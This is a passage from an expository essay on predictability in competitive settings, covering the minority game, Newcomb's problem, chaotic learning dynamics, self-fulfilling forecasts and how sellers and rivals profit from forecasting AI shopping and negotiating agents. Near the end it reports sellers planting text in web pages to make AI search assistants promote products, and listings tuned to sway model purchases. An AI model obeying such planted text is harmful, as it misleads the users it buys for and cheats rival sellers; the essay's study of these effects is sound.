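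If the agents remember five rounds, P = 32, and the number of agents needed is 32 / 0.3374, or about 95. Roughly 63 of them will each have settled on one table, and 32 will still be switching, the same as the number of patterns. With 31 agents, the public record would still help to forecast the winner.

| Rounds remembered | Patterns (P) | Agents needed for H = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | about 24 |
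| 5 | 32 | about 95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 3,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

In Kyle's market, ten independent competitors were enough to remove most of the advantage because there was only one secret to compete over. In the minority game, each extra round that players remember doubles the number of competitors needed, because they must cover every pattern that might help. So no fixed number of competitors is always enough. A thousand traders may be plenty if they all watch the same three signals, but far too few if the profitable patterns involve twenty.

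These figures come from a very artificial game. It has no prices in its basic form, everyone bets the same amount, and agents cannot leave or invent a strategy. Moro describes its relation to real markets as conceptual. The transition is more robust than the exact value of 0.3374. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, by Challet, Chessa and colleagues, agents' wealth grew or shrank with their results, so unsuccessful ones lost influence, and the transition still occurred, though at a different value of P/N.

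### Unpredictable, but only in one sense

H = 0 rules out only forecasts that use just the last m winning sides and treat every appearance of a pattern alike. Challet and colleagues note that agents of a different kind can profit from other sorts of predictability. Moro shows a simulated game with 301 agents and a memory of two rounds, where P/N is about 0.013, far below the threshold, so H is zero. Yet the number of agents on each side moves in visible cycles.

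The scoring rule can produce such cycles. Suppose A wins after the pattern AB. Every table that lists A after AB gains a point, so when AB next appears, many agents pick A, the A side is too large, and B wins. The time after that, many pick B and A wins. Over many appearances of AB, each side wins half the time, so H is zero. But someone who remembers which side won the last time AB appeared could often forecast the winner. That takes a longer memory than the agents have, so this is another contest that is efficient for its players but not for a stronger observer.

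An unpredictable game can also be wasteful. The agents do best collectively when they split almost evenly, because that gives the most winners. If 301 agents tossed coins, the gap between the two sides would typically be about 17, with perhaps 142 winners and 159 losers. Near the threshold, adaptive agents do better than this. When P/N is very small, they do far worse, because large majorities choose the same side and lose, and the typical gap grows in proportion to N instead of its square root.

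This happens because switching tables reduces H but does not directly reduce the waste. Moro shows, in an approximate mathematical treatment, that the agents behave as if they were minimising something closely related to H. Once H is zero, adding agents can't reduce it further, but it can still make the majorities larger.

Moro describes simulations by Cavagna in which, in each round, all the agents received the same random string instead of the real list of winners. The size of the fluctuations, the share of settled agents and H were all unchanged. The agents' behaviour depends on all of them reacting to one shared signal, and it hardly matters whether the signal contains any information.

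### Crowds and copies

Large majorities form because many agents use similar tables. With a memory of five rounds, a table has 32 rows and there are 2^32 possible tables, more than four billion, so any two of 1,000 agents will hardly ever hold the same one. But two tables that differ in only one row will nearly always name the same side. Moro puts the number of completely different tables at about P, the number of rows, which is only 32 here. When there are far more agents than that, many of them have tables that nearly agree, so they usually choose the same side.

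With fewer agents, a crowd may face a second group whose tables give the opposite choice in every row, so the two groups cancel out. This cancellation produces the game's most even splits, near the threshold. Differences between agents are therefore useful when they lead to different choices in the same situation, and agents can hold thousands of distinct strategies and still mostly choose alike.

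At the other extreme, suppose that all 95 agents are identical and deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. They see the same history, so they all pick the same side and lose. Anyone with a copy of the agent can run it on the public history to see which side it picks, and win by choosing the other. Adding another thousand copies makes the majority larger but no harder to forecast.

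H can be zero even here. Suppose every agent has the same two tables, and the second names the opposite side to the first in every row. The agents receive Cavagna's random signals and follow the first table whenever the two tables' scores are level. In the first round they all follow the first table and lose, so the second moves ahead. In the second round they all follow the second table and lose, which levels the scores, and the cycle repeats. After any given signal, A wins half the time, so H is zero, yet anyone who knows the two tables and whether the round is odd or even can forecast every winner.

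Copies can matter even when they are a minority. Suppose some of the 95 agents are identical and the others toss independent fair coins. Someone with a copy runs it and bets on the side it doesn't choose.

| Identical copies among 95 agents | How often the bet on the opposite side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99% |

The coin-tossers split almost evenly, with a typical gap of nine or ten agents between the two sides, so twenty copies that always choose the same side are nearly always in the majority. An observer who holds a copy can therefore predict the result almost every time, even if copies make up only a fifth of the population. If the other agents could adapt, they would learn to avoid the copies' side, and the observer's predictions would be less reliable.

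The argument holds only if the copies receive the same input and make no independent random choices. Two copies will act differently if each has its own record of past dealings or draws its own random numbers. If each copy tossed its own fair coin, the result would be the coin-tossing game again. Human competitors always differ somewhat in what they have seen, whereas software copies can start out identical. Researchers have begun to put language models into games like these.

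### Competitors who learn differently, or who are not competing

Most real populations are mixed. Galla and De Martino studied games in which only a share q of the agents learn by the standard rule, responding to the sizes of the two sides as they observe them. The other agents misjudge the effect of their own choice, each by a different amount. Enough agents will bring H to zero unless q is itself zero. But as q shrinks, the value of P/N at which H reaches zero also falls towards zero, so the number of agents needed for a given P grows without limit.

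Their guarantee does not cover agents that subtract their own effect from the total before they judge a strategy, though such agents might sound more sophisticated. If a fraction of the agents do this, a different kind of transition seems to come first and some predictability remains. An agent of this kind knows that joining a side makes that side larger, so it presumably has less reason to chase a small imbalance.

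Other variants add traders who have their own reasons to trade, whom Challet and colleagues call producers. Each producer holds one table and follows it whatever happens, as a business might sell foreign currency whenever a customer pays. Producers put predictable behaviour into the market, and the agents who adapt, called speculators, reduce H by profiting from it. Producers lose money on average, but they lose less when there are more speculators to take the other side of their trades. Without producers, speculators can win only from one another, and their total wealth shrinks towards zero because the minority game always has more losers than winners. Noise traders make the gap between the sides more erratic but have no effect on H.

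Producers also raise the number of competitors required. In *Impact of meta-order in the Minority Game*, Barato, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2011) gave each speculator a single table and let it sit out whenever the table had been losing. With one producer per pattern, H reached zero at about 4.15 speculators per pattern, or about 133 speculators and 32 producers for 32 patterns.

They then took a game with 400 patterns and added a trader who bought a fixed amount in every round for 2,000 rounds. With 2,000 speculators, enough to keep H at zero, the price rose quickly at first, levelled off as the speculators adapted to the buying, and returned to its old level when the buying stopped. With only 400 speculators, the price rose steadily while the buying lasted, and part of the rise was permanent. The larger population needed time to adapt, though, and if the buying stopped well before the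 price had levelled off, some of the rise remained.

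## Why does it matter whether the players' interests are opposed?

In the minority game, every agent wants to make the choice most others don't, so an agent the others can predict loses. The same is true in matching pennies. But in Newcomb's problem, a player may do better by being easy to predict, so a player's predictability measures its loss in the first two games and its gain in the third.

Suppose that a player stakes $1 a round on matching pennies against an opponent who forecasts the player's coin correctly with probability p and shows whichever side beats the forecast. The player loses $1 with probability p and wins $1 with probability 1 − p, so the average result is

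(1 − p) − p = −(2p − 1).

In Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the player to leave the visible $1,000 behind. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the player makes. A player who takes one box then expects p × 1,000,000, and a player who takes both expects 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000. Taking one box is better by

(2p − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000,

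which is positive when 2p − 1 is more than 0.001, or p more than 50.05%.

| Predictor's accuracy | Matching pennies, average per round | Newcomb, one box | Newcomb, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | −$0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | −$0.20 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | −$0.80 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The threshold assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of player. In a crowd where 90 people in 100 take one box, a predictor that always expects one box is right 90% of the time without telling one person from another. Everybody finds the million, and the ten who take both boxes get $1,000 more. In general, taking one box earns more on average only if the accuracy for people who take one box and the accuracy for people who take both add up to more than 100.1%. Here they are 100% and 0%, so the sum is too low.

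### Is the million a reason to take one box?

Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it brings about, reject the calculation for Newcomb's problem. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and the player cannot change that now. If q is the chance that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. On this view, the first calculation treats the player's choice as a cause of the million being there, when it is only evidence of it. Umbrella sales are likewise evidence of rain but do not cause it.

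Defenders of the first calculation, usually called evidential decision theorists, reply that a rule recommending both boxes reliably makes its followers poorer. If the predictor is 90% accurate, people who take one box leave with $900,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $101,000. Causal theorists answer that the boxes usually held different amounts for the two groups, and that anyone who took one box and found the million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Philosophers still disagree about which probability a chooser should use.

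The two sides agree that a player who could act before the predictor does, and reliably commit to taking one box in a way the predictor would notice, would cause the million to be there. With a 90% accurate predictor, even a causal theorist should pay up to $799,000 of the expected winnings for a way to make that commitment. Randomising protects a player in matching pennies, but it doesn't help here. In the version that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the player to decide by something like a coin toss.

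### Learners who chase each other

In both games so far, the predictor's accuracy was given. But players who meet repeatedly have to learn to forecast one another, and each one's learning changes what the other has to forecast. Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated this in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* using experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that behavioural economists have found describes fairly well how people learn in laboratory games.

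Each player keeps a score for every available move. After each step, the rule updates the score of move i and then turns all the scores into probabilities:

new score of i = (1 − α) × old score of i + average payoff of i against the opponent's current mix

probability of i = e^(β × score of i), divided by the sum of the same expression over all moves.

The memory loss α is the share of the old score that a player forgets at each step, so α = 0 means perfect memory and α = 1 means only the latest step counts. The intensity of choice β measures how strongly a player favours moves with higher scores. If β = 0, all moves are equally likely.

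Suppose the Mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time. Heads then earns the Matcher 0.2 a round and tails earns −0.2. If β = 1 and the scores start at zero, the Matcher shows heads 60% of the time after one update. If the Mismatcher doesn't change, a second update raises this to 69% with perfect memory and leaves it at 60% with no memory. If β = 10, the Matcher shows heads 98% of the time after the first update. But the Mismatcher is also learning, so as the Matcher shows heads more often, the Mismatcher shifts towards tails, and the Matcher then has to do the same.

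Galla and Farmer studied larger games, in which two players had 50 moves each. They drew the payoffs at random, kept them fixed while the players learned, and varied Γ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are uncorrelated. Their 2011 preprint left out positive correlations, which they considered less realistic. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, report that Galla and Farmer also examined positive correlations and found many stable outcomes when players had long memories. For two players, the results are roughly as follows.

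| Payoffs | Players who forget quickly | Players with long memories |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed (Γ = −1) | Settle | Settle, unless they forget nothing at all |
| Partly opposed or unrelated | Settle | Cycle or become chaotic |
| Partly shared (Γ above 0) | Settle | Settle on one of many possible outcomes |

A player settles when its probabilities stop changing, though it may still choose at random. The probabilities repeat in a cycle but never in chaos, where a tiny difference in the starting scores grows until it changes all the later probabilities. If such a difference doubles every 100 steps, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity being measured after about 3,000 steps.

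Galla and Farmer found the most complicated chaos when the correlation between the players' payoffs was about −0.6, rather than at exact opposition (−1), and the players had almost perfect memory. They wrote that they did not understand why. They describe investing as a game that is not zero-sum, so markets also fall between exact opposition and fully shared interests. Total payoffs in their chaotic games had calm periods broken by bursts of large changes, as share prices do.

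### Could a forecaster keep up?

Whether past play helps predict what happens next depends on the motion's dimension, which is the number of independent quantities that drive it. Someone watching a cycle or low-dimensional chaos can look for a past moment that resembles the present and expect the same thing to happen next. If the motion has two dimensions, about a hundred past observations are enough to find a match within a tenth of the range in each direction. With twenty dimensions, it takes about 10^20. Galla and Farmer conclude that high-dimensional chaos is effectively random for anyone who learns only from past play, and they conjecture that every learning method fails in some games.

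The conjecture goes well beyond the simulations, which used one learning rule. According to the abstract of the published version of *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), complicated games generate unpredictable behaviour "at least for some learning algorithms". The simulated rule contains no randomness, because each player updates on the opponent's probabilities, as if they played very many rounds between updates. Someone who knew the payoffs, the rule and the exact scores could compute every future probability until rounding errors grew too large. The chaos therefore makes forecasting much harder for observers who see only the play than for those who have the program.

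It is also unclear how often people's play falls in the chaotic region. Galla and Farmer took estimates from earlier laboratory experiments, which together suggest that α/β is about 0.03, low enough to put many non-zero-sum games in or near the chaotic region. But the estimates varied a lot between games, and the subjects chose among only a few moves.

### More players make settling harder

Sanders and colleagues used the same rule for any number of players. The result depends on α/β, the ratio of how fast players forget to how strongly they react. Above a threshold, play settles on a single outcome from any starting point. For unrelated payoffs and very many moves, the 2016 preprint gives this threshold as √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718.

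| Players | Play settles if α/β is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

For a given α/β, adding players eventually takes any such game out of the stable region. In two-player zero-sum games, chaos appears only as α/β approaches zero, but with three or more players it appears over a range of values that widens as players are added. Players' behaviour can therefore fail to settle even when their interests are fully opposed.

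The evidence for large groups comes from a calculation. Simulating a game with ten players and ten moves each requires a hundred billion random payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, with four moves each. In those small games, play settled somewhat more often than the calculation predicted. They found that the calculation matched the simulations better as the number of moves increased, but they checked this only for two players.

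Extra players here make it harder for anyone's behaviour to settle, whereas in the minority game they made the winning side harder to forecast from public history. This can happen even if the players are bad at the game, and a player whose strategy never settles may be losing heavily to anyone who understands the rule the player follows.

### Zero-sum games against coordination games

Cheung and Piliouras (2020) proved in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm in computer science, is chaotic in zero-sum games and calm in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff. This seems to contradict the table of two-player games. Multiplicative weights is the same rule with α = 0, so its users forget nothing.

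Matching pennies shows how both findings can be right. Let a be β times the Matcher's score for heads minus its score for tails, and let b be the same for the Mismatcher. Both are zero when the players choose 50:50. Close to that point, the learning rule becomes

new a = (1 − α)a + βb

new b = (1 − α)b − βa.

Each step rotates the point (a, b) around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by √((1 − α)² + β²). With perfect memory (α = 0), this factor is √(1 + β²), which is more than 1, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. If β = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. If the players instead forget 1% of their scores at each step, the distance halves about every 140 steps. Two players in a zero-sum game therefore settle if they forget a little and react weakly, but drift away from the equilibrium if they forget nothing.

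Cheung and Piliouras measured how a cloud of nearby starting points spreads. They had shown in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) that in zero-sum games the cloud's volume grows exponentially, which forces some nearby points apart. In matching pennies, the cloud's area grows by a factor of 1 + β² at each step near the equilibrium. If both players instead gain from matching, the minus sign in the second equation becomes a plus, and the area shrinks by a factor of 1 − β². A shared lean towards heads or tails then grows and disagreement fades, so the players soon both show heads or both show tails, depending on where they started.

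The algorithm matters as much as the game. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights adds twice the latest payoff to each score and subtracts the previous one, so it reacts early to a trend. Cheung and Piliouras proved that this version reverses both results.

| Algorithm | Zero-sum game | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Cloud expands | Cloud shrinks |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Cloud shrinks | Cloud expands |

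So whether players' interests are opposed or shared does not by itself determine whether their behaviour is predictable. Volume is also an imperfect guide to predictability, because a cloud of starting points can shrink in volume while stretching in one direction. This happens in the coordination game above, where two nearly identical starting points on either side of the tie lead to opposite conventions.

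Most games are partly zero-sum and partly cooperative. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, split any two-player game into a zero-sum part and a cooperative part. For example, an outcome that pays Alice 3 and Bob 1 is a shared payoff of 2 each, plus a transfer of 1 from Bob to Alice. The two parts' effects on the cloud add up, and if the zero-sum part is always larger, multiplicative weights is chaotic almost everywhere. This condition holds for a substantial family of games, so chaos doesn't require the players' interests to be exactly opposed.

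### Chaos is not good play

Drifting away from the equilibrium makes a player easy to beat. Cheung and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights in zero-sum games has a property they call extremism. Starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium lead to moments when each player almost always makes one particular move, even in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time.

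A player can favour one side heavily for many steps. Suppose that β = 0.1 and a player of matching pennies has reached 99.9% heads. Each step can change the player's lean, measured in log-odds, by at most 0.2, so it takes at least 20 steps before tails is even 5% likely. An opponent who knew this would win at least 95% of rounds during that time. Nobody can predict which side the player will favour far in the future, because tiny errors in the starting point grow too large. The player's long-run average is close to the equilibrium mix, but the next move is still easy to forecast. Best play has the opposite pattern, since each move is an unpredictable toss of a fair coin but the probabilities never change.

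Players who react very strongly are even easier to predict. If each chooses the best response to the other's last move, play in matching pennies repeats every four rounds: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads, with the Matcher's coin first. The Mismatcher always shows the opposite of the Matcher's last coin, so a Matcher who notices this can win every round by alternating heads and tails.

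Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, classified all games with two players and two moves under a version of this learning rule. In games like matching pennies, where the players' best answers go round in a circle, play cycles or becomes chaotic in a low-dimensional way if players react quickly. In coordination games, play settles down. They also consider the objection that cycles should die out because a player who spots one can outguess the other and do better. They reply that forecasting takes resources, and that a mix of sophisticated and simple players can itself produce complicated behaviour. Grossman and Stiglitz similarly argue that costly research leaves some patterns in prices. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* reports that people who reason a few steps about one another's reasoning can sustain a stable group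 cycle that is profitable for them.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001) showed in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that replacing simple learners like these with perfectly rational ones does not solve the problem of forecasting each other, and that perfect rationality can cause it.

The example is a game of matching pennies played for prizes. The Mismatcher buys the Matcher an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, the Matcher buys the Mismatcher a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which player showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these prizes, and their tastes never change. They play once a day and see each other's moves.

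Suppose the Mismatcher has alternated for ten days and seems due to show tails. The Matcher forecasts tails and, being rational, shows tails for certain. But if the Mismatcher also forecasts well, it expects this and shows heads, so the Matcher's forecast is wrong. Any forecast that leads a player to one certain move fails in the same way. For both to forecast well, at least one of them must be about to randomise.

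A rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same, and this almost never happens. Suppose the Mismatcher forecasts that the Matcher will show heads with probability 0.127. The Mismatcher's two moves are then worth the same only if their tastes for the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation. After ten days there are 4^10, or about a million, possible records of play, so there are at most about a million possible forecasts. If the tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that they fit any of these equations is zero, and it remains zero when every later day is included. So almost surely neither player ever randomises, and on any given day at least one of them is forecasting badly.

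This argument covers players who care only about today. Extending it to patient players takes most of the work in the proof, because patient players could in principle follow complicated plans that involve no randomness and are still predictable some of the time. The full theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The underlying game has two players, is zero-sum, and has only equilibria in which both players use every move with some probability.
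- Small random amounts, drawn once before play starts, change each player's payoffs, and each player knows only their own.
- Each player always chooses what is best given their forecasts, and values the future less than the present by any amount.
- The players learn about each other only from the moves they see.

If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the true probability goes to zero. A player can fail this test without being wrong in every period. The published abstract claims only that a bad mismatch happens a positive fraction of the time, though the abstract of an earlier manuscript claimed that it happens "in almost every time period".

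In 1993, as Foster and Young recount, Kalai and Lehrer showed, more hopefully, that rational players do learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Nachbar then argued that this condition is hard to meet. In the prize game, each player might begin by believing that the other tosses a coin with some fixed, unknown bias. Each would then respond by choosing heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, which no coin of fixed bias does, so both starting beliefs would be false.

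The theorem is strong because it covers every learning method and every starting belief. Its assumption of exact optimisation is its weak point as a description of real agents. If the random amounts are tiny, two players willing to give up a tiny sum could both toss fair coins and both correctly forecast 50:50. The theorem also doesn't cover players who can inspect one another, because a player who can read the other's tastes, or run a copy of the other's program, has information beyond the observed moves.

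The theorem applies to the players' forecasts of each other, and an outsider may be better at predicting their overall behaviour. Foster and Young give the example of players who assume that the opponent's past frequencies will continue and choose the best response. When such players play matching pennies, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium mix. An outsider who predicted these frequencies would be right, even though each player's forecasts of the other's next move keep failing.

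### Agents who gain from being predicted

Forecasts fail in this way only when the players' interests are opposed. If both players gain from matching, the Matcher's forecast of heads leads it to show heads, the other player foresees this and shows heads too, and the forecast comes true. Suppose each player wins $1 when the coins match and loses $1 when they differ, and the second player forecasts the first correctly with probability p. Both then earn 2p − 1 dollars on average, which is what a player forecast with the same accuracy would lose in the opposed game. Being predictable helps both players when they want to coordinate, so the two delivery robots in a corridor should follow a rule such as "keep right". Populations of AI agents can develop conventions of this kind without instructions.

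In bargaining, the players' interests are partly opposed, and a player's payoff depends on which behaviour the other side can predict. If an item costs a seller $60 and is worth $100 to a buyer, a buyer who knows that the seller's agent accepts any offer above cost will offer $61. A buyer who knows that the agent refuses everything below $95 will pay $95. The two agents are equally predictable, but the first earns $1 and the second $35. Economists call the second agent's advantage commitment, and it depends on the buyer predicting the refusal and believing it. If the buyer's agent is equally certain never to pay more than $65, there is no sale and both sides lose the gain from trade.

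A player can commit to taking an action with a certain probability. A railway that charges a $3 fare and fines fare-dodgers $50 deters people who care only about money if it checks more than 6% of passengers, because 6% of $50 is $3. The railway gains if passengers know that it checks 10% of them, but loses if they can tell which ones it will check. So an agent may want others to know how often it takes each action without being able to predict its individual actions. Language models can fail to make their individual actions unpredictable when they play matching pennies.

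A player also benefits from being predicted in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does. But suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability p, because it is a similar program in a similar situation. Cooperating then yields 3p on average and defecting yields p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, so cooperating is better when p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Two identical, deterministic programs with identical inputs always make the same choice, so p = 1, and cooperating yields 3 while defecting yields 1.

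The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and the same dispute applies. A causal theorist says that the other program's choice does not depend on this one's, so defecting still earns more, while an evidential theorist recommends cooperating. The disagreement disappears if each program can read the other's text before choosing. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself earns 3 against that copy. If someone replaced one of the two with a different program, the remaining one would defect, and the replacement would earn at most 1. Here changing one program causes the other to behave differently, so a causal theorist would also leave both programs as they are.

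Even simple learners without such reasoning sometimes end up cooperating. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), another version of the work by Pangallo and colleagues, reports that the learning rule experience-weighted attraction may settle on mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only for some parameter values.

### Forecasts that stay true after everyone reads them

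A correct public forecast can exist even though people may react to a forecast and make it wrong, which seems to be the same problem that Foster and Young's players face. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, in a paper on election predictions, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in a paper on the predictability of social events, showed this independently in 1954. In an election, for example, if a poll says that a candidate will win 60% of the vote, some supporters may stay at home, and other voters may want to join the winning side.

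Let R(f) be the share of the vote that the candidate gets if the pollster publishes the forecast f. The pollster needs a forecast for which R(f) = f. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote, R is continuous. Its graph starts on or above the line R = f and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

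Suppose that 60% would vote for the candidate if there were no poll, or if the poll forecast a tie, and that every point the forecast adds above 50% drives away 0.3 points of support. Then

R(f) = 0.60 − 0.3 × (f − 0.50).

If a candidate would get 60% of the vote when the published forecast is 50%, but loses 0.3 points for each extra point in the forecast because some voters prefer the underdog, then a forecast of 60% produces a result of 57% and is wrong. A forecast of 57.7% comes true. If voters prefer winners, so that each extra point attracts 0.3 points, a forecast of 60% produces 63%, and the forecast that comes true is 64.3%. To find the correct forecast, the pollster has to know how voters react, which is hard to measure. The proof shows only that a correct forecast exists.

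The same reasoning applies to the El Farol bar problem. If all 100 people go when they expect fewer than 60 and stay at home otherwise, R jumps from 100 to 0 at a forecast of 60 and never meets the line, so no public forecast can be right. If instead their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a forecast of f brings 100 − f people, so a forecast of 50 is correct. These differences make the total predictable even though people are trying to avoid one another.

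The forecast that a share would cost 110 on Tuesday could also stay true after everyone reacted to it, unlike the forecast that it would rise by 10 that day. In matching pennies with known payoffs, no public forecast of which side a player will show next can stay true if both players believe it and act on it, but a forecast that each player will show heads with probability one half can. When payoffs are private, there is still a forecast of probabilities that would stay true, but Foster and Young's players cannot learn it from each other's moves.

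Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. Suppose a bank can pay everyone if few customers withdraw their money, but fails if most do. Customers who trust a forecast that nobody will withdraw leave their money in the bank, while customers who trust a forecast that everybody will withdraw take theirs out. Either forecast would come true, so a forecaster whom everyone believes chooses the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish.

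## Who gains from forecasting AI agents, and can they act on the forecast cheaply?

Being predictable costs an agent money only if somebody profits from the forecast at its expense, as rival traders do in a share market. Different parties forecast an AI agent that buys toothpaste, haggles over a car or sorts invoices, and some of them want the same thing as its owner.

| Use of the agent | Who profits from forecasting it | What a correct forecast earns | Who loses |
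|---|---|---|---|
| Trading shares | Rival traders | A better price | The agent's owner, who sees the loss in the account |
| Buying goods | Sellers and shopping platforms | More sales or a higher price | Rival sellers, and sometimes the buyer |
| Negotiating | The other side | A price closer to the agent's limit | The agent's owner, who rarely learns that a better deal was possible |
| Ordinary work for a user | The user | Less time spent checking | Usually nobody |

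Patterns disappear fastest in trading. If news raises a share's value from $100 to $100.10 while a dealer's program is still offering to sell at $100.02, the first buyer to reach the exchange gains 8 cents a share. That purchase uses up the outdated offer, so the opportunity ends even if the dealer hasn't noticed the mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that researchers who examined the London Stock Exchange's message records found that such races are frequent and last microseconds.

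### What sellers can earn from a shopping agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how shopping agents choose products. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash screenshots of a mock online shop, each showing eight products in two rows of four, and asked the models to buy something suitable for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

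They then fitted a standard statistical model in which each product has a score, and a higher score makes a purchase more likely. If a change to the page adds Δ to a product's score, its chance of being chosen rises from p to

p × e^Δ / (1 − p + p × e^Δ).

With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score, raising a 10% chance of being chosen to 24%. The scoring model also gives the price change that would cancel each effect.

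| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The experiment typically changed prices by about 30% and rarely doubled them, so the largest figures are extrapolations, and the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. A seller also has to know which model is shopping, because GPT-4.1 chose most often from the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 from the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the third and fourth.

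Allouah and colleagues next tested what a seller could do with this kind of information. For each kind of product, they picked one listing and gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and the rivals' sales. They asked it to rewrite the listing without inventing anything, then reran the same 200 shuffled pages with the new listing. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

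Results varied widely around these averages. Of the 24 combinations of product and model, 18 showed no statistically significant change, and the other six showed gains of 9 to 24 points. A leather desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front. With the same title, it gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

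Acting on such a forecast is cheap. Suppose a query costs one cent and the seller makes $5 on each sale. Testing the old title and the new one on 200 pages each takes 400 queries, which cost $4. With GPT-4.1, the average rewrite is worth 5.6% of $5, or 28 cents, for every purchase agents make in that category, so the test pays for itself after about 15 such purchases.

A seller could also charge more and keep the same sales. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge after adding a single sentence to a listing. They showed models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added a sentence to one listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, mostly older ones.

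Six of the sentences won at least 95% of the choices at equal prices, but the premium they supported ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On $100 headphones, one seller could add less than $2 and another more than $21 before losing half the choices. Some sentences, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", may tell the buyer something useful. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" earned one of the largest premiums against a rival listing that read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which means the same thing.

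The retailer can profit from forecasts too. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) considers a retailer that chooses which products an AI can see, while the AI ranks them and shows the customer the top few. Suppose the AI shows one product, picked with probability proportional to its weight, and the customer always buys it.

| Product | Weight | Retailer's profit per sale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $2 |
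| B | 3 | $10 |
| C | 2 | $8 |

The retailer expects to make $5.60 per customer with all three products available and $9.20 if it hides A. The customers who would have bought A never find out that it was in stock.

### Rival sellers lose first

When a rewritten title wins a sale, the seller who would otherwise have made it loses, while the buyer may get an equally good product at the same price. So other sellers have the strongest reason to respond, and they can do so by rewriting their own titles. Shares of purchases add up to 100%, so if every seller does this, the average gain in share is zero. Earlier research that Buecheler and colleagues cite found that when sellers planted text in their pages to make AI search assistants promote their products, recommendation rates fell for all products as the practice spread.

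As with index funds, competition can use up the profit from a well-worded title without changing how the agent responds to titles. But sellers can't all be in the top row, so they have to bid for a place there, and much of its value probably goes to the platform.

### Negotiating agents that give away their limits

In a negotiation, the other side has the most to gain from a forecast. For example, a buyer who knows that the seller's agent will accept anything above its cost of $60 can offer $61.

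Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. They gave the seller's agent the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent its user's budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The agents could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

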